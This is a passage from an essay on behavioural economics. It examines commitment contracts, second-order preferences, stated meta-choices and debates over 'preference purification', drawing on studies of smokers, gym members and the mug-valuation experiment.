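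Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tried something similar with Filipino smokers in 2010. *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* cites their study as evidence that people may deliberately seek to constrain themselves. Smokers could put money into an account for six months and then take a nicotine test. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account accepted. But the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference remained in a surprise test after a year. If the offer made no difference to those who turned it down, about 27% (3 ÷ 11) of those who accepted it quit because of it.

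Toussaert's 2018 laboratory experiment looked for people who restrict their options even though they expect to resist temptation. Participants did a tedious task during which they could be tempted to read a story instead of concentrating. They first ranked menus with and without access to the story. Toussaert then used a random procedure to assign the menus, so some people who had preferred not to have the story had to face it. Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts for someone who is tempted and resists. Nearly all of those who then faced the temptation did resist it, so their preference for not having the story is hard to explain as a precaution against reading it.

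People can also come to regret commitments they chose. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for falling behind. Average savings at the bank rose a lot, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. Signing up showed what they hoped to do, but many misjudged what saving would require.

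### Gym members who committed to exercising less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, list 33 studies of how many people accept commitment contracts, and question whether acceptance is good evidence that people know they have a self-control problem. They recruited 1,248 members of a gym in a large city in the American Midwest. Members chose between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional option never pays more, so the obvious reason to choose it is to motivate oneself to go. It was chosen by 49% of members, compared with 64% when the threshold was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16. Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition made about 3.5 more visits.

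The researchers then offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only to members who visited fewer than 12 times. Depending on the threshold, between 27% and 34% of participants chose a contract to go less. Nearly half of those who chose a contract to go more also chose the one to go less at the same threshold. It makes no sense to want both, because one encourages a member to reach 12 visits and the other discourages it.

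Misreading and inattention don't seem to explain these people's choices. Members who expected to go often were more confident of meeting a contract to go more and less confident of meeting a contract to go less, so they had understood the difference. Excluding everyone who failed an attention or comprehension check, or who picked an obviously worse option, reduced demand for the contracts to go less only from 31% to 30%. Carrera and colleagues think it more likely that people misjudge what such contracts are worth to them, or that some like to say yes to offers or feel pressure to do so.

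Even unbiased errors can make commitment look more popular than it is. Suppose only 5% of people want a commitment contract, and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong option. Then 14% will choose the contract (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), and most of them won't want it.

Carrera and colleagues asked members what they would pay for a higher reward per visit, a way to measure the wish for commitment that errors distort less. If a member expects to go 8 times regardless of the reward, an extra $1 per visit is worth $8 to her. If the extra money would make her go a little more often, and she values the $1 increase at well above $8, she must also value the change in her own behaviour. Individual answers are noisy, but the errors tend to cancel out in the average. On average, members would have paid between $1.78 and $3.00 for their future selves to make one more visit.

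So the members did want to change their behaviour. But those who would pay most for the change were no more likely than others to choose a contract to go to the gym more, even among members who refused the contracts to go less. The researchers also told some members how often they had gone and warned them that people at this gym tend to overestimate their visits. This raised what members would pay to change their behaviour but made them less likely to choose the contracts to go more. Someone who learns that she will probably miss the target also learns that she will probably lose $80, which makes the contract less attractive.

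These results come from one gym and one kind of contract, and Carrera and colleagues do not claim that every commitment is a mistake. A smoker who risks her own savings for six months may have thought harder than someone filling in an online form. But unless a study also offers people a matching contract to do the opposite, we can't tell how many of them actually wanted to restrict their later choices.

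### Three reasons to lock up the cigarettes

Suppose a smoker would pay to have her cigarettes locked away next week and would refuse a contract to smoke more. She has at least three possible motives. She may want to abstain next week but expect to prefer smoking when the time comes, like Strotz's dieter. She may expect to abstain anyway but want to avoid the discomfort of resisting. Or she may have a second-order preference to be someone who prefers abstaining.

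The first motive also gives her a reason to want different preferences next week, but only because they would change what she does. The third motive is harder to detect if she wants a different preference for its own sake, like the man who visits his father every Sunday.

An experiment could separate the motives by making a smoker three offers. The table shows how she would respond to each if she had only one of the motives.

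| Offer for next week | Expects her preference to change | Dislikes resisting | Wants a different preference for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock away cigarettes that she would otherwise smoke | Pays | Pays | Pays nothing |
| Lock away cigarettes that she would otherwise resist | Pays nothing | Pays | Pays nothing |
| Make her prefer abstaining, when she has no cigarettes and feels no discomfort | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays |

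Toussaert's experiment comes close to making the second offer. It gives good evidence that some people would restrict their options even if doing so didn't change what they did. But Ji's model allows for people who do this to avoid guilt rather than temptation, so an experimenter would also have to ask participants what they expected to feel.

The third offer matters most for second-order preferences and is the hardest to make. A researcher would have to keep the smoker away from cigarettes, relieve her discomfort, and then offer a treatment that made her prefer abstaining for a week and wore off completely. If she wanted the treatment, its effect on her behaviour or comfort could not be the reason. No such treatment exists, so the researcher can only describe it and ask whether she would want it, and she would give up nothing by answering either way.

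People may also commit themselves in advance for other reasons. In the laboratory study *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants often committed to options that required effort or waiting, and doing so helped them. A model in which people commit to raise their motivation fitted their decisions better than one in which they commit because they expect their willpower to fail. For example, someone may book a personal trainer to get more out of the gym, without distrusting herself.

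### Coin tosses and the act of choosing

Halldén's rule suggests another way to infer second-order preferences from ordinary choices. Under it, a person would rather keep the preference that marks the larger difference in value, and she reveals which difference is larger by choosing between coin tosses. In 1981, the philosopher Nils-Eric Sahlin tested whether people's second-order preferences match the ones their coin-toss choices imply.

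A researcher can ask people which of two preferences they would rather keep and which of two coin tosses they would choose, then check whether the answers match. According to Ji, Sahlin's results supported a link between the two answers.

A match would give us some reason to think that people can compare their preferences sensibly and care more about keeping the ones that matter more to them. But Halldén's rule doesn't account for a wish to lose a preference, so evidence for the rule wouldn't help us recognise a reluctant smoker. She might care more about the difference between smoking and abstaining than about almost anything else, and still want to stop preferring to smoke.

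Tests based on choice also assume that choosing does not itself affect how well off a person is. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024), the economists Douglas Bernheim, Kristy Kim and Dmitry Taubinsky argue that it can, because people may feel guilt or pride about what they choose. If so, watching people choose is not enough to find out what is good for them. Letting them choose a menu first doesn't help, since they can also feel guilty about that choice.

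Suppose a grandson likes salad but thinks he ought to eat his grandmother's burger. Lunch is worth 5 to him if there is only salad, and 4 if she serves both, because he eats the salad and feels a guilt of 1. If she asks him in advance whether to serve salad alone or both, asking for salad alone would make him feel a guilt of 1.5, because he would be turning down her burger before she had even made it. That lunch would be worth only 3.5, so he asks for both. An economist who saw this choice would conclude that he is better off with both. In fact, he would be better off if she served only salad without asking him, because he would feel no guilt.

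Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky propose an econometric method that combines people's choices with their reports of their well-being. In the grandson's case, we could compare how he felt after salad-only lunches he had asked for with how he felt after those he had not. Ji suggests using the method to test his prediction that an altruistic dictator can be better off without the split that pays both players most, as long as the difference in money is small. If a planner removes that split, the dictator has no reason to feel guilty about its removal.

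The method is only as reliable as the self-reports it uses. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that people's ratings of their own lives depend partly on what they are thinking about at the time. Reported well-being may also leave out some of what a second-order preference is about. For example, a woman who wishes she cared more about distant strangers might expect to be less happy if she did.

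### Asking people what they would want themselves to choose

Economists could ask a person which of her preferences she endorses. Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, proposes doing this when a person's choices conflict. In his example, Norah chooses an apple over a chocolate bar a week in advance, but takes the chocolate bar when the day comes. Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule counts one option as better than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, so it doesn't rank Norah's two snacks. A rule that considers only deliberate choices would probably rank the apple higher.

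Ferreira would ask Norah which of her choices she would want herself to repeat. If she says she would want herself to choose the chocolate bar in both situations, he counts the bar as better for her at that time. He calls such answers stated meta-choices and treats them as an observable measure of second-order desires or volitions. They differ from predictions, since a smoker may expect to smoke tomorrow and still want herself not to.

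Asking people whether they endorse their choices can distinguish mistakes from choices that only look like mistakes. An economist might classify both a smoker's relapse and a student's evening of television as failures of self-control. If the smoker says she would not want herself to do it again, and the student says he is happy to put off his work, only the smoker has made a mistake by her own standards. A government could then offer help with quitting to the smokers who want it and leave the others alone.

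Ferreira draws only limited conclusions from these answers. If a smoker always smokes but says she would want herself to abstain, he concludes that an observer should take no view on which is better for her, because her words and actions conflict. He would therefore oppose a ban on smoking but support free appointments with a specialist. A person's answers also apply only to the time when she gives them. If Norah says while hung over that she wouldn't want herself to go to the theatre again, her friend would be right not to invite her today but wrong to stop inviting her altogether.

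Some evidence suggests that people care about what kind of person they are. Ferreira cites a 2014 study in which Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked many American adults to make hypothetical trade-offs between more than 100 aspects of well-being, two at a time. Among the personal aspects, being a good, moral person who lives by one's own values ranked 4th in importance, and being the person one wants to be ranked 22nd. Wanting either is not quite a second-order preference, since people may want to be kinder or braver without thinking of any particular preference they would like to have.

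Ferreira's question is similarly limited because it is about what a person would want herself to choose, which may differ from what she would want to prefer. The man who visits his father out of duty would say that he wants himself to visit again next Sunday, but we couldn't learn from that answer whether he would like to want to go. We would have to ask him that directly, supposing that he would go whether or not he wanted to.

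### A wish to look good

A smoker who tells her doctor that she wishes she didn't want cigarettes may mean it, or may just be saying what she thinks doctors like to hear. Ferreira expects people to answer honestly about most of what they buy and the work they do, because they have little reason not to. He worries more about topics such as tax avoidance, where they may deceive others or themselves, and about surveys that might influence policy, where they may answer strategically. He suggests having people sign an oath to tell the truth, giving them information and time to reflect, and asking the same question in several ways.

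An oath may discourage lying, but not self-deception. Someone can sincerely believe that she wishes she preferred abstaining because she thinks any sensible person would. She has mistaken thinking the wish respectable for having it. Her report would be as sincere as the reluctant smoker's, and both would give the same answer on an anonymous questionnaire.

We also have to distinguish wanting to look good by giving a certain answer from wanting to look good by having a certain preference. A man who would like to enjoy opera because his colleagues would admire him really does want to enjoy it. His motive is a little vain, but Frankfurt never required second-order volitions to have noble motives. Another man doesn't want to enjoy opera but says he does in order to seem cultured. Promising that nobody will learn their answers should change what the second man says but not what the first man says.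 If we also asked them to imagine that nobody would know which music they enjoyed, the first man might no longer want to enjoy opera.

Actions can help reveal second-order preferences, as Hirschman thought. If two smokers say they want to lose their taste for cigarettes, but only one takes up a free and private offer of treatment, we have more reason to believe the one who does. The other may still be telling the truth, since her wish may be weak or she may have little hope of success. Actions can also reflect a desire to please. Carrera and colleagues suspect that some gym members accepted contracts because they felt they should. People can even use their reputation as a commitment device. *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* notes that the drawbacks of a cigarette may include looking uncool, and that people may use such drawbacks to correct their future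 behaviour. A smoker who tells all her friends that she wants to quit may be trying to impress them, to make it embarrassing to smoke in front of them, or both.

### Reconstructing an ordering without mistakes

Carrera and colleagues estimated that the gym members who chose the 12-visit contract lost an average of $18.69 each. Part of the loss came from forfeited payments, since 35% of members who wanted the contract and received it missed the target. To calculate the total loss, the researchers had to decide which of a member's conflicting preferences to count. They used her long-run preferences and ignored the extra weight she gives to the present when deciding whether to go today. They describe this assumption as common but not uncontroversial.

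When people choose inconsistently, many behavioural economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have preferred without those mistakes. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues designed one such method, mainly for medical decisions. Researchers take a patient's hypothetical choices and fit a realistic model of decision-making that allows for departures from expected utility. They use that model to derive the preferences of an expected-utility maximiser, which a doctor can use to decide on the patient's behalf. Hausman has called this general approach "preference purification".

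Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification treats each person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences when the person chooses. Economists try to recover the inner agent's preferences, but they have no psychological theory of how this agent thinks or why its preferences would be consistent.

Their examples show why this matters. In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had first received the mug as a gift, and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with money. If one student gave both answers, she would be inconsistent, but we couldn't say whether she valued the mug too little the first time or too much the second. (Some cases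 are easier. If two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who chooses the dearer one has presumably made a mistake.)

Perhaps better reasoning would lead her to one answer. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the case for "nudging" people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake in a cafeteria when it is at the front of the counter. Suppose he had the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. The cake's position might stop mattering to him if he had a firm view about cake that he had failed to act on. But if he is equally happy with cake or fruit, the sight of the cake may settle his choice, and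 he has made no mistake for his new abilities to correct.

Hausman agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that purification needs one. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets every binge as soon as it is over. We don't need a theory about a hidden part of her mind to say that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational.

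Beck (2022) develops this reply in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* by distinguishing two ideas of rationality. Procedural rationality depends on how people form their attitudes. If purified preferences are the ones that correct reasoning would produce, it is natural to look for something inside the person that does the reasoning. Structural rationality, which Beck takes mainly from Broome, depends only on whether a person's attitudes fit together. Someone can be procedurally rational without being structurally rational. Suppose a billionaire will give you enough money to save humanity if you believe that *p*, believe that *p* implies *q*, and also believe that *q* is false. Good reasoning might lead you to accept the offer, but your beliefs would then be inconsistent.

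On Beck's account, a person's purified preferences are the ones they would have if their attitudes met the requirements of structural rationality. No part of the person has to hold these preferences already. Similarly, an editor can say how a paragraph would read without its contradictions, even if the author never had a consistent version in mind.

This answers the charge that purification depends on a false psychology. But an editor can often remove a contradiction in several ways, and structural rationality likewise allows several ways to make preferences consistent. The student with the mug would be consistent if she always valued it at the same amount, anywhere from $3.12 to $7.12. The traveller whose preferences among three cities form a cycle could break it by reversing any one of them. Beck accepts that his account faces challenges and suggests combining it with the view that preferences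 matter to welfare economists as evidence of what is good for people. On that view, an economist would not need to find the one true ordering behind someone's choices, but would still need a reason to trust one repair over another.

In Hausman's example, the woman could become consistent by giving up her binges or by ceasing to regret them. We favour the first because she regrets the binges and is concerned for her health. Her regret is close to a second-order preference, and Ferreira's question would be one way to ask about it. But the regret supports the reconstruction only if it is reasonably stable. If she regretted her binges every evening and her restraint every morning, her reports would be as inconsistent as her choices, and we would again have no way to tell whether to treat the binges or the restraint as the mistake.
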